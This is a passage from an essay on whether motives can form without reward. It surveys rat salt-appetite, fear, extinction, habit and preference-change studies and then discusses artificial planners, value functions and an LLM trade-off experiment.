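Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, studied salt deficiency, which laboratory rats almost never have because their food contains plenty of salt. Twelve rats learned that when a metal lever came out of one wall with a sound, a pulse of water about three times as salty as seawater would run through a tube into their mouths. The salty water made them gape in disgust. A lever on the opposite wall signalled sugar water, and a third lever signalled nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away when the salt lever appeared, and some pressed themselves against the far wall.

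One night, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that produce a strong appetite for salt. The next day they presented the levers without any salt water. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, and within seconds they were sniffing, grasping and nibbling it. They had not tasted the solution since the injections and had always found it disgusting. Their interest in the sugar lever and the lever that signalled nothing did not increase, so the drugs hadn't simply made them more active.

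Later that day the rats tasted the solution again and mostly liked it. Five days after the test, when their sodium had returned to normal, they partly went back to avoiding the lever, although their last taste of the solution had been pleasant.

Temporal-difference learning alone can't explain this, because it would raise the lever's negative value only gradually, and only after the rats had tasted the salt and found it better than expected. The lever's new attraction wasn't grounded in origin, because the rats' past experience of salt had been entirely unpleasant. They had learned only that the lever comes before a salty taste, and when their bodies changed, that knowledge was enough to make them approach a lever they had always avoided.

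Byrnes considers one way that past reward could still explain the rats' behavior. The rats may have been slightly short of salt at times while growing up, and their feed may have tasted slightly salty, so they could have learned weakly that salt is good when the body lacks it. He thinks this is unlikely but worth checking.

The rule is more probably innate, since a shortage of sodium can kill an animal before it has time to experiment. Dopamine neurons respond to salt in a way that fits this explanation. According to *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, tasting salty water normally reduced the activity of these neurons in rats. After the researchers depleted the rats' sodium, the same taste produced a larger peak than sugar had. Salt can therefore be punishing or rewarding, depending on the state of the body. If the lever alone could trigger the innate response, its attraction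 was grounded in the animal's present state, though not in past reward.

### Rescaling a learned value

Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, had already proposed a formula for such changes. They start from the usual value of a cue, r + γV(s′), where r is the reward that the animal has learned to expect, and add a factor κ for the state of the body. It equals 1 if the body is as it was during training, rises above 1 when the animal's need grows, and falls towards 0 when the need shrinks. The factor can multiply the reward or shift it:

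pull of the cue = κr + γV(s′)

pull of the cue = r + log κ + γV(s′)

With κ = 1, both versions give the ordinary learned value. For the salt lever, suppose that r is −1.3 and that nothing of value follows, so the last term is 0. If the rat's need for salt raises κ to 5, multiplying gives

5 × (−1.3) = −6.5

The lever would then repel the rat more strongly than before. Adding the natural logarithm of 5, which is about 1.61, gives

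−1.3 + 1.61 = +0.31

Only the version that shifts the reward can make a repulsive cue attractive while keeping the order of the animal's preferences. Multiplying by a negative number would also make the cue attractive, but Zhang and colleagues point out that it would reverse that order. Suppose a rat values weak, medium and strong salt solutions at −1, −2 and −3. Multiplying by −1 would make the strongest solution, which the rat had disliked most, its favourite. Adding 2.5 to each value gives 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5, which keeps the order.

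The formula describes the change but doesn't fully explain it. A stored value of −1.3 doesn't indicate whether the cue signals salt or a bitter taste, so a brain that stored only this number couldn't determine that a need for salt was relevant. Robinson and Berridge conclude that the rats must also have remembered the sensation of saltiness, separately from how unpleasant it had been. That memory is part of the world model. The rats combined a belief about what was coming with an innate rule about how good it would be, and neither alone would have drawn them to the lever.

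In the formula, κ acts on the next reward but not on later ones. Suppose two cues come one after the other before sugar with a reward of 1, and let γ be 0.9. If κ rises to 2, the multiplying version gives the second cue a pull of 2 × 1 = 2. The first cue has no reward immediately after it, so its pull remains

2 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

Zhang and colleagues tested this prediction with amphetamine, which can make reward cues more motivating, much as an appetite does. They recorded from the ventral pallidum, an area that helps turn reward signals into action, and found that the drug mainly strengthened its response to the cue just before the sugar. The distance between a cue and its reward may also explain why the thirsty rats behaved so differently from the salt-deprived ones.

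### The lever and the flap

In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, Byrnes describes two ways a change in the body can alter motivation. The first depends on learning. The assessor that predicts valence receives the feeling of thirst as an input, so a rat that has enjoyed sugar water while thirsty learns to give the thought of sugar water a high valence whenever it is thirsty. The second is innate and is an example of the override mode. The assessors predict the same bodily reactions to a salty taste, such as salivating, whether or not the rat needs salt, but the Steering Subsystem responds to these predictions differently when the rat needs salt.

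Neither the salt-deprived rats nor the thirsty rats without earlier experience could use the learned pathway, so Byrnes has to explain why the innate pathway worked for salt but not for sugar water. He thinks the main reason is timing. The salt lever stayed out for eight seconds, and the salt water arrived as the lever retracted. The thirsty rats had to press a lever, walk to a food tray and push open a flap before they could drink. Byrnes proposes that predictions of bodily reactions fade almost to nothing within seconds, or after a few intermediate steps, while predictions of valence extend much further into the future.

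His human example is someone whose crush has agreed to a date once he gets a proper job. Two months later he is checking the spelling in a cover letter. The task has some appeal because it leads towards the date, but his heart doesn't race as it would if his crush were about to walk into the room and ask him out.

The best evidence for this proposal comes from an observation in Bernard Balleine's 1992 study of incentive learning. He trained hungry rats to press a lever for food, then tested them when they were full. They kept pressing the lever frequently but did not open the flap to the food tray. Rats trained while full and tested while hungry pressed the lever slowly but opened the flap often. The change in hunger immediately affected flap opening, the action closest to the food, but it affected lever pressing, which came a few seconds earlier, only after incentive learning.

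The smell of food behind the flap could have produced this result. However, a more systematic follow-up study in 1995 found that incentive learning mattered slightly for actions with almost immediate results and more for actions further from the food. Zhang and colleagues' formula predicts a similar pattern if it applies to actions as well as cues, because κ would change the value of opening the flap but not the value of pressing the lever.

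Dickinson had a similar experience on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine that evening and vomited. The next morning he was thirsty and set off happily to buy more watermelon. He felt sick only when he got close enough to see the fruit, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth. On Byrnes's account, the prospect of watermelon kept its old valence, and Dickinson felt the new disgust only when the fruit was near.

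Robinson and Berridge explain the contrast with earlier studies differently. In their experiment the lever signaled that salt was coming, whatever the rat did. They think such signals can take on a new value directly, whereas rats that have to choose an action rely more on remembering how good its result was. An experiment that Dickinson and a colleague published in 1983 is compatible with both accounts. Some rats pressed a lever for salty water and got plain water from time to time without pressing. For others it was the reverse. When the researchers later deprived the rats of salt and disconnected the lever, both groups pressed it equally often, so it didn't matter whether pressing had produced the salty water. Rats that had tasted the salty water more often in training pressed more.

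Byrnes thinks that being in the cage was enough to make these rats expect salt, that this expectation gave positive valence to whatever they thought of doing, and that pressing the lever was an obvious thing to do. The rats' need for salt made them more energetic but did not direct them towards the action that had produced salt. A belief about the best means to an end would have a much stronger effect if it worked as explicit utility estimates are supposed to.

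Explicit estimates are mostly about results months or years away. If predictions of bodily reactions fade as quickly as Byrnes suggests, the innate pathway can't make a plan for such distant results appealing through the results themselves. The plan would need a learned valence, or some thought along the way that is rewarding at the time, such as imagined approval. Byrnes allows that the fading may be less severe in monkeys and humans than in rats, so the rat experiments don't show how far ahead a person's innate responses can reach.

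### Fear of a shock that never comes

In the salt experiment, the rats' bodies changed while their knowledge stayed the same. Researchers can do the reverse with people by telling them something new.

In *Activation of the left amygdala to a cognitive representation of fear* (2001), Elizabeth Phelps and colleagues told participants that an electric shock might come while one image was on the screen, and that another image meant they were safe. No shock was ever paired with either image. Participants still sweated more when they saw the threatening one. Their left amygdala also became more active, especially in those who sweated most. The amygdala is one of the brain areas that animals need to learn fear from painful experience.

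A sentence had given the image an emotional effect that no experience with the image could explain. But every adult has felt pain, and most have had a small shock from a door handle or a jumper, so the instruction connected a neutral image to something the participants already strongly disliked. Many other studies of threatened shocks are even less informative, because participants try the shock beforehand so that the researchers can find a level that is unpleasant but bearable.

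Raes and colleagues (2014), in *Do CS-US Pairings Actually Matter?*, tested how much experience adds once people have the information. They told 32 participants that a shock would follow each of two fractal images, but delivered shocks after only one. They gave participants an explanation for the missing shocks so that they would still expect them later. In the test that followed, participants expected shocks equally after both fractals and sweated about equally, though at first they reported more fear of the fractal that had come before shocks. Because everyone in the study had felt the shock, it shows what a person needs to experience to fear a new signal for a known pain, but not for an unknown one.

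Sweating also doesn't show that a person will act. *Safe from Harm* (2012), by Simon Dymond and colleagues, compared people who had learned by experience to avoid a shock with people who avoided it because of instructions. Both groups avoided it to a similar extent. The participants had already been through fear conditioning with real shocks, so here too the instructions could have worked through a dislike that experience had made vivid.

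Unlike fear based on experience, fear based on instructions seems to depend on consciously seeing the threat. Olsson and Phelps (2004) showed participants pictures of faces, some of which were replaced by another picture too quickly to be consciously seen. People who had received shocks with a face, or had watched someone else receive them, reacted to the face even when they couldn't consciously see it. People who had only been told about the shocks reacted only when they could see the face. Their fear seems to have depended on recognising the face and recalling what they had been told about it. One would expect this if a belief directed an existing fear towards the face without giving the face a lasting value of its own.

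### Learning from imagined events

Imagining an event can change what people like even if they learn nothing new from it. In *Forming attitudes via neural activity supporting affective episodic simulations* (2019), Roland Benoit and colleagues asked people to imagine meeting someone they liked or disliked at a place they felt neutral about. Afterwards, they liked the place more if they had imagined a liked person there. They knew no meeting had happened, and they had no new evidence about the place.

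In *Learning from imagined experiences via an endogenous prediction error* (2025), Aroma Dabas and colleagues asked participants to imagine pleasant and unpleasant events with people they knew. Participants came to prefer the acquaintances with whom they had imagined unexpectedly pleasant events. A model of learning from prediction errors best described their changing preferences, and brain scans linked those errors to activity in the striatum. The participants' brains seem to have processed an imagined pleasure somewhat like a real reward.

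Imagined harm can have a similar effect. In *Aversive Imagery Causes De Novo Fear Conditioning*, Erik Mueller and colleagues (2019) trained people to form an unpleasant mental image whenever a certain cue appeared. They then repeatedly showed the cue with a neutral face. Participants came to find that face more threatening than other faces and startled more easily when they saw it, although nothing bad had happened to them in its presence and nobody had told them it was dangerous.

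These findings give some support to Byrnes's claim that merely imagining something can be rewarding, which previously had little direct evidence. People in these studies acquired new preferences from events they only imagined. The effects were on ratings and bodily reactions over a short period, so the findings don't show that imagination can keep someone working for years.

These results give less support to the idea that an explicit judgement can motivate by itself. When a participant imagined a pleasant afternoon with an acquaintance, her preference changed because the imagined afternoon felt pleasant, not because she concluded that he was a better person than she had thought. It presumably felt pleasant because she had enjoyed similar afternoons before. A person who judged that a plan had the highest expected utility but pictured nothing enjoyable about it would have no imagined reward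 to learn from.

### Whether there was always something to redirect

Knowledge can change motivation before experience does. Someone with her first migraine will take an unfamiliar, bitter pill because a doctor tells her it will help, even if she has never felt relief after swallowing anything bitter. A theory in which each object becomes attractive only through its own past association with reward can't explain her behavior or that of the salt-deprived rats.

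Byrnes's theory can explain why a doctor's advice motivates a patient to take a pill, because she already wants the pain to stop and the advice connects the pill to that wish. In the experiments, innate responses to salt or pain and learned feelings about friends provide the existing value. The participants who worked for a meaningless fractal after an instruction had at least agreed to try to do well. None of these cases tests whether a judgement can motivate someone without drawing on an existing value.

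Moral argument comes closer, because it can give people a reason to give up something they enjoy for no benefit to themselves. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,332 university students to classes on the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each class read a philosophical article and discussed it for 50 minutes. The researchers then obtained campus food receipts for 495 of the students. The share of purchases of $4.99 or more that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% among students in the classes on meat, and stayed at 52% among the others.

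Some students had watched a video about the subject, so distressing images might have influenced them more than the argument did. The same researchers therefore repeated the study in 2021 and showed factory-farm footage to only half of the students who read about meat. Meat purchases fell again, with no detectable difference between students who had seen the footage and those who had not.

The students seem to have bought less meat because an argument changed their minds about whether eating it was right, not because they had first found vegetarian meals more rewarding. Nagel and Scanlon would say that a judgement had produced a new motive. The two halves of the class did not differ, which makes it harder to attribute the change to disturbing images. But the argument was about animals' suffering, and most of the students presumably disliked suffering already. They had also discussed the article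 in front of classmates whose approval many of them probably wanted.

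## Whether learned values last when reward stops

Byrnes thinks the brain never stops correcting its value function towards primary reward. On this view, a motive should fade once its rewards stop, as the depressed woman's interest in jazz did. If some motives last anyway, they don't need continued reward to maintain them, even if reward originally produced them.

### Extinction

Suppose a tone has regularly come before food, and a rat runs to the food tray whenever it hears the tone. If the tone keeps sounding but no food comes, the rat gradually stops running. Psychologists call this extinction.

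The Rescorla-Wagner model, a forerunner of temporal-difference learning, treats extinction as unlearning. With a learning rate of 0.5, three trials without food reduce the tone's value from 1 to 0.125. If the rat then spends two weeks in its home cage without hearing the tone, the model makes no further updates, so the value should still be 0.125 when the tone returns.

Real animals respond more as time passes after extinction. In an experiment described in *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models*, Quirk taught rats to fear a signal, extinguished the fear, and then tested separate groups after delays of up to 14 days. Rats tested after longer delays showed more fear. According to *The computational nature of memory modification* (2017), an extinguished response can also return when the animal encounters the food or shock again without the signal, or when it goes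 back to the place where it first learned the response. Rats that have stopped pressing a lever in one box may also start again in a different one. Human cravings may behave similarly. *Minding the Gap* (2021) reports that even after repeated exposure without smoking has extinguished a smoker's craving at the sight of an ashtray, the craving can return with time or after a cigarette.

Extinction therefore doesn't erase what the animal first learned. The rat may form a second memory, that the tone no longer brings food, and this memory competes with the original. In a made-up example, the original memory might add 1 to the tone's value and the new one subtract 0.9, leaving 0.1. If the new memory loses half its strength in two weeks while the original lasts, the total rises to 0.55, even though the rat has had no more food with the tone.

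Byrnes is right that motivation usually fades when an expected reward keeps failing to arrive, so learned values do depend partly on continued reward. But the drop in value seems to apply mainly to the time and place in which the animal was disappointed. Byrnes could accept this by making time and place inputs to the value function. The original value would then last without reward for as long as the animal stayed away from the signal.

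### Clicks, buzzers and tokens

Animals can come to work for a signal that predicts food. Psychologists call such a signal a conditioned reinforcer. In *The Behavior of Organisms* (1938), B. F. Skinner described rats that had learned that a click came just before food. When he then gave them a lever that produced only the click, they learned to press it, but the pressing soon died away.

Conditioned reinforcers can last much longer if the original reward was unreliable. Donald Zimmerman reported in 1957 that rats persistently pressed a lever for a buzzer. The buzzer had only sometimes come before water, and the lever only sometimes produced the buzzer. A rat used to hearing ten buzzes for every drink has little reason to think anything has changed after nine buzzes without water. The simple rule doesn't predict this persistence, because it removes the same fraction of a value each time the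 reward fails to come, however reliable the reward used to be.

In the calculation about Skade's proposal, ten plans without reward reduced the weight on utility estimates from 0.5 to about 0.17. A real person would have learned to trust her estimates through experience with plans that often failed for reasons beyond her control, so her trust might survive many more than ten failures. It would still have come from reward.

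Tokens add a complication, because an animal can know what a token is for. John Wolfe found in the 1930s that chimpanzees would work for poker chips they could exchange for grapes, and preferred these to chips they couldn't exchange. People can revise a token's value even faster. When a government announces that an old banknote will be worthless from Monday, people can lose interest in it without a series of failed purchases.

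### Working for food they no longer want

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson devised a test of whether an animal's action depends on the current value of its result. A rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. The researchers then make the pellets unappealing, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by making it sick after it eats them. They then let it press the lever again, but deliver no food. Rats press less than they would for food they still want if their training was moderate, but keep pressing if it was much longer.

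Psychologists call the persistent pressing a habit because the sight of the lever seems to trigger it, regardless of how much the rat now values the food. The rat no longer wants the pellets, so only the action has outlasted the reward. The test is also short and delivers no food, so the rat doesn't learn during it that pressing still produces food it dislikes.

Some of the persistence may come from long experience with the food rather than practice with the lever. Overtrained rats that were no longer hungry kept pressing even after they had eaten some pellets in that state, but they pressed less after they had eaten more. They had learned many times during training that pellets were good, and it took more experience to change this. We would expect this if a learned value needs continued reward to last.

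Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that people form such habits too. Participants pressed keys for two snacks and then ate one of them until they no longer wanted it. Those who had trained for one day pressed less for that snack, but those who had trained for three days did not.

Other researchers have struggled to repeat this result. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts, two of which closely copied Tricomi's experiment. In another, participants pressed pedals to avoid shocks to their wrists, and the researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. Participants who had 33 practice trials for each signal were no more likely to keep protecting the safe wrist than those who had two.

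Two later attempts to repeat Tricomi's result also found no effect of longer training. The researchers suggested that most participants had already formed habits on the first day. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) offer a simpler explanation, which is that many participants still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. When they reanalysed the data from both attempts, the people whose liking for the snack had fallen least also tended to change their pressing least, although the correlations were weak (0.20 and 0.28). Their own experiment used money and made one of the two outcomes a loss. Two thirds of participants then clearly adjusted their behavior, and the share who didn't was smaller after longer training.

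Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023), in *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, had more success outside the laboratory. Participants could dig for gold worth real money by opening a phone app whenever they liked. Each visit cost a little gold. On one day, participants learned from the app that their warehouse was full, so further visits could only lose them money.

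| Experiment | Participants | Shorter training | Longer training | More habitual after longer training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| de Wit and colleagues, first copy of Tricomi | 64 | 1,897 presses on average | 8,642 presses | No |
| de Wit and colleagues, second copy | 51 | 2,105 presses | 11,407 presses | No |
| Vázquez-Millán and colleagues | 107 | 1 day | 3 days | No |
| Gera and colleagues | 133 | Warehouse full on day 3 | Warehouse full on day 10 | Yes, on the main measure |

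In Gera and colleagues' statistical model, a full warehouse reduced visits by about 88% after short training and by 77% and 72% in the two groups with long training. So habit accounted for some needless visits, but even the people with the most practice mostly stopped. A second index, which the researchers had planned in advance, was almost the same after short and long training (0.47 against 0.45).

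Perhaps people do form habits but suppress them when they have time to think. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025), longer practice biased people towards their old responses when they answered within about a second, but hardly at all when they took two or three. In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) gave people 1,440 practice trials over six sessions. When the correct response to a signal changed, participants often made the old one if they had less than half a second to prepare, but much less often if they had longer. When one of the rewards lost its value and they only had to withhold a response, extra time made no such clear difference. By then, participants' scores on a test of which signal led to which reward had also fallen from 93% to 79%, and those who remembered less tended to make more mistakes. Some may have kept responding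 because they had forgotten which reward the response earned.

Human habits are weak evidence that a motive can last without continued reinforcement, because a habitual response that a person overrides within a second can't keep her working on a project for years. Habits may still help explain how people control their movements.

### Liking a snack more without any reward

Preferences can also change when nobody gives or withholds a reward. In *Changing value through cued approach* (2014), Tom Schonberg and colleagues introduced cue-approach training. Participants see pictures of snacks one at a time on a screen. With about a quarter of the pictures, a tone sounds and participants have to press a button quickly, which earns them nothing. After about an hour, they choose between pairs of snacks that they had valued equally beforehand. Among snacks they already liked, they typically pick the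 one that came with the tone about 60% of the time, where chance would be 50%.

The effect is modest but lasts surprisingly long. Salomon, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2018) ran the procedure with 255 people in ten samples and still found the effect one to six months later (*The Cue-Approach Task as a General Mechanism for Long-Term Non-Reinforced Behavioral Change*). The procedure also worked with faces and abstract fractals, but not with unpleasant pictures. Researchers in several laboratories had found the effect in more than 30 samples by 2019, according to *Enhanced Bottom-Up and Reduced Top-Down fMRI Activity*.

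Participants might have enjoyed pressing the button in time, and this small success could have served as a reward. *Mechanisms of Choice Behavior Shift Using Cue-approach Training* (2016) tested that explanation. When the tone sounded as soon as the picture appeared, participants could still succeed, but their preferences didn't change. The paper suggests that the procedure works because people pay close attention to a picture while they wait to see whether they must respond.

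In Byrnes's formula of weights and activations, attention could do this by raising activation. If a snack has a weight of +5 and attention raises its activation from 0.5 to 0.6, its score rises from 2.5 to 3. The same change would lower the score of an unpleasant picture with a weight of −5 from −2.5 to −3, which fits the failure with such pictures. On this account, training amplifies a value that reward produced earlier. The explanation works less well for fractals, since few people have strong feelings about them.

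Cue-approach training bears on grounding in origin because it changes preferences without reward, which is a counterexample to the claim that reward causes all such changes. The exception is small. It also gives little support to explicit utility estimates, because participants came to prefer a snack by pressing a button while looking at it, not by judging it better.

### Liking what one has chosen

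In a standard experiment from the 1950s, people rate some items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. They usually rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. If choosing an item raises its value, someone who picks a plan because she calculated that it was best might come to want it simply because she chose it.

But the ratings could move apart even if choosing changed nothing. Suppose a woman's real liking for two holiday destinations is 6 and 5, but she first rates both 5.5. She chooses the one she really prefers, then rates them again, this time accurately at 6 and 5, and seems to have changed her mind. Chen and Risen made this objection in 2010 and tested it by asking some people to choose only after they had rated everything twice. According to *Cognitive Dissonance Resolution Is Related to Episodic Memory* (2014),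 the ratings moved apart by about as much as in the usual order, although a later choice can't have influenced them. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, complained that researchers were still publishing studies with this flaw.

Better-controlled studies suggest that a real effect remains. A 2021 meta-analysis by Enisman and colleagues, limited to studies that avoid the problem, found an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. Its duration is less certain. *When Flexibility Is Stable* (2012) describes an early experiment in which people's ratings of jobs had moved apart 15 minutes after they chose one, but not after 90 minutes. However, Tali Sharot and colleagues found in 2012 that hypothetical choices between holiday destinations still influenced people's ratings two and a half to three years later, but only if people had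 made the choice themselves.

The holidays were imaginary, so no pleasant trip can have rewarded the choice. Byrnes could suggest that people like to think of themselves as good choosers, and that this self-image rewards them for liking what they chose. Even without such a reward, the destinations were already fairly attractive, and choosing one made it only somewhat more attractive.

### Motives that outlive their source

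In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, the psychologist Gordon Allport (1937) argued that adult motives routinely outlast the needs they came from, which he called functional autonomy. One of his examples is a sailor who first went to sea to earn a living and is now a rich banker. He no longer needs the sea but longs for it more than ever. Another is a good workman who can't bring himself to do a careless job, even when careful work costs him money and nobody praises it. Allport accepted that one could trace such motives back to infancy, but he argued that the original needs no longer sustain them: "Whatever bond remains, is historical, not functional."

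Allport knew that simple conditioned responses die out without reward, so he had to explain why some motives don't. He also had to answer an objection from William McDougall, who asked why walking and getting dressed don't become passions when people practise them so much. Allport replied that a skill motivates people only while they are still mastering it. A child learning to walk does it for its own sake, but an adult walks to get somewhere. Art, science and love can motivate people for life because nobody fully masters them.

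This answer weakens his case against upkeep. Someone still improving at her craft often has small successes, which may be rewarding. Allport's student who takes a course because it meets at a convenient hour, and then finds the subject absorbing, seems to have replaced one reward with another. The sailor may enjoy his memories of the sea, as people in the imagination experiments enjoyed imagined meetings. One of Allport's animal examples avoids some of these complications. Olson irritated rats' ears with a chemical, and a month after the experiment began the rats were still cleaning their ears unusually often, although a microscope showed no irritation. But cleaning may have been pleasant in itself, and nobody recorded whether the habit lasted beyond that.

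Money is a poor example of autonomy. Allport mentions a businessman who no longer needs more money but ruins his health to carry on with his plans. His money still buys comfort and respect, so his pursuit of it has never undergone extinction. A miser who spends nothing may still be reassured that he could. We could tell whether either man's motive had become independent only by seeing what he did after he learned that his money was worthless.

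A vocation is harder to judge. Allport thought that concern for health, food, sleep or family could not explain Louis Pasteur's devotion to research. This example counts against anyone who recognises only a few bodily needs, but Byrnes's list of drives is much longer, and Pasteur's work also brought him discoveries and fame. People who go on for decades with neither success nor recognition would be better cases. Byrnes would say that they imagine recognition, but unless he can show this independently, his explanation is no better supported than Allport's.

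Hunger strikes show that a motive can outweigh a bodily need. Bobby Sands, an Irish republican prisoner, died in 1981 after refusing food for 66 days. He could have ended his physical suffering at any time by eating, so whatever sustained him outweighed a primary reward that was immediately available. His hunger may have been weaker than the length of the fast suggests, because people who fast completely often stop feeling hungry after a few days. Sands also had constant support, including from prisoners who joined the strike and voters who elected him to Parliament during it. His refusal is therefore strong evidence that a motive can last without food or comfort, but not that it can last without approval. A prisoner who starved in secret for a principle that nobody he knew shared would be better evidence of that.

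## Artificial agents that plan from a stated objective

The rats and people in these experiments had brains with evolved drives, so their behavior can show whether brains need reward to form motives, but not whether every planner does. Programmers can build a planner that has no drives and has never received a reward.

Suppose someone writes a program that predicts the results of each plan, calculates a number from them and carries out the plan with the highest number. The number is the proportion of shirts with an odd number of buttons, Byrnes's example of a goal that motivates nobody. In the program's world, four of the ten shirts have an odd number. Sewing one more button onto three of the others would raise the proportion to 0.7. Making five new shirts with seven buttons each would raise it only to 0.6, so the program sews on the buttons.

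So a planner doesn't need any past reward to act on a utility estimate. If people do, the reason lies in how brains work.

### What the wiring does

Byrnes could reply that the programmers have done the job valence does in a brain. Any agent needs some quantity that makes it act when high, and in this program a line of code gives that role to the formula's result. Without that line, the program would still rank its plans correctly but never carry one out, like the woman who concludes that the gym would be best but stays on the sofa.

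The formula also resembles a primary reward, except that the program applies it to outcomes it has only predicted. The program can correct a miscount of the buttons, but nothing it learns can change how much the formula values them. Reasoning about what a plan would cause can therefore change the program's estimates, but reasoning about what is worth causing cannot.

Programmers could go further and make the standard itself a belief. The world model would contain an entry labelled "what is good", which the program could revise in response to a better argument, and the planner would maximise whatever the entry currently described. An argument could then change what the program pursued, with no reward at any stage. The planner's rule would work like an inborn circuit for sincere judgements, which is computationally possible but which Byrnes has to deny people have.

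Byrnes objects that a brain would have trouble building one. Another LessWrong commenter suggested that human values are quantities in the world model. Byrnes asked how the right quantity would get labelled, and what would happen if a person's world model contained no suitable quantity. The genome can't attach the label in advance, just as it can't pick out the neurons that will come to represent "candy shop". The commenter guessed that evolution had built a good deal of structure into this part of the world model, but didn't know what it was. The labelling problem is a real difficulty for anyone who thinks that judgements motivate people directly. Engineers face it too, because a large neural network also forms its own representations, and they can't simply look up which one means "good".

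The same commenter gave up part of the proposal for another reason. People sometimes act against their values and know it at the time, so whatever controls their actions from moment to moment can't simply be their estimate of what they value.

### Three ways to build in an objective

Unlike the shirt planner, MuZero has to learn its estimates of reward and value from the rewards it observes. Its search relies on those estimates, and it also learns to predict which moves the search will favour. Programmers can't just tell MuZero to collect odd-buttoned shirts; they would have to reward it for shirts and let it practise. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes predicts that future brain-like AI will have more in common with MuZero than with large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots.

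The computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed another design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). A fixed module, the intrinsic cost, measures how bad a state is for the agent, and a trainable critic predicts later intrinsic costs. The planner looks for the actions with the lowest predicted total cost. The planner can apply the fixed module to imagined states, so the agent could avoid a harm it had never experienced if the module recognised that harm. Another module, the configurator, can change how much each part of the cost counts during a particular task. The agent could therefore take on new aims, but argument couldn't alter the fixed module.

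A goal-conditioned agent, which learns to reach many goals and takes the current goal as an input, comes closer to acting on an objective that someone hands to it. Nangue Tasse, Rosman and James (2022), in *World Value Functions*, trained such an agent in a simulated grid of four rooms. During training, the agent lost 0.1 for each step and gained 10 for ending the trial in the middle of either of two rooms. It also kept separate values for ending at every other place and penalized itself heavily whenever it ended somewhere it hadn't intended to, and so it learned how to reach every place in the grid.

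The researchers then gave the agent the reward function for a new task, such as reaching any of the hallways between rooms. It could work out the best route without further learning. Suppose that ending at a hallway ten steps away earned nothing in training, so that its value was −1, the cost of the walk. If the new task pays 10 there, the value becomes

−1 + 10 = 9

A hallway twenty steps away is worth 8, so the agent goes to the nearer one. It learned how to reach the hallway from past rewards, but its preference for the hallway came only from the new reward function. The proofs cover only predictable worlds in which tasks differ in their final reward. Even so, the agent separates knowing how to get something from wanting it, which is hard to do in people because they usually learn both from rewards at the same time.

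### World models inside value functions

All of these designs separate prediction from evaluation, but a value function trained only on reward can contain a lot of information about how the world works.

Action values for a single goal usually reveal little about where actions lead. Suppose a maze has an exit worth 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Two cells that are each two steps from the exit have the same value, 0.81, so an action's value can't show which of them it leads to. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) uses additional goals to tell such cells apart. If one cell is one step from a second goal and the other is three steps from it, their values for that goal are 0.9 and 0.729. An action that leads to the nearer cell is then worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for that goal, compared with about 0.66 for an action that leads to the other cell.

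P-learning holds the values of a trained agent fixed and adjusts a model of the world until the values follow from it, whereas ordinary value learning adjusts the values until they fit the world. In a grid of four rooms, P-learning recovered the rules of movement almost perfectly from a single goal. It needed 4 goals in a windy version of the grid and 20 in a version with random teleporting.

In the most surprising result, the researchers extracted the world model of a simulated robot arm that had learned only to reach four positions. They trained new policies entirely inside this model, for goals such as moving at a particular speed. These policies were close to the best possible, although nobody had trained the original agent on speed.

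Learned values can therefore contain knowledge about the environment, but that knowledge does not supply a goal. P-learning needs the reward function as well as the values, because a value of 0.81 could come from an exit worth 1 two steps away or an exit worth 0.9 one step away. The new policies aimed at certain speeds because the researchers supplied a reward for speed. The original agent's values contained the information needed to reach those speeds, but its training had not made it try to reach them.

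In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) looked for knowledge in an agent's critic by changing one detail of a situation at a time and recording how the critic's estimate changed. The agent played Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. It received a reward of 1 the first time it completed each of 22 achievements, and gained or lost 0.1 when its health rose or fell.

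A player can mine a diamond only with an iron pickaxe. In 95.6% of 3,483 situations, the critic gave its highest value to the version with both the diamond and the pickaxe. In another test, water and food each raised its estimates most when the agent's health was low and it was short of that resource. This pattern held in 82% of situations for water and 83% for food. A critic trained only on reward had therefore learned to value food more when the agent was hungry, a rule that Pezzulo and Rigoli had to build into their model.

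A critic that added one bonus for a visible diamond and another for owning an iron pickaxe would also pass the diamond test. However, a separate bonus for the pickaxe is unlikely, because the trained agent's critic usually gave lower estimates when the agent had extra tools and materials. An agent with these items has already collected many of the available rewards. The results come from one trained agent, and they show that its critic responded to the right combinations, but not that it could predict what would happen after each action.

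Byrnes and Skade both pictured a simple value function with no information about locks. These critics are more sophisticated, so an artificial agent's value function could evaluate complicated plans better than Skade supposed. But the critics learned to rate states highly because reward had followed similar states, so they don't show that a belief can create value without reward.

### Pains and pleasures in a sentence

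Anyone can give a language model an objective by typing it. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) told nine models to get as many points as possible by choosing 1, 2 or 3, with each number worth that many points. Every model chose 3 in all 50 runs. The researchers then told the models that choosing 3 would also cause a momentary feeling of pain, and gave the pain an intensity from 1 to 10.

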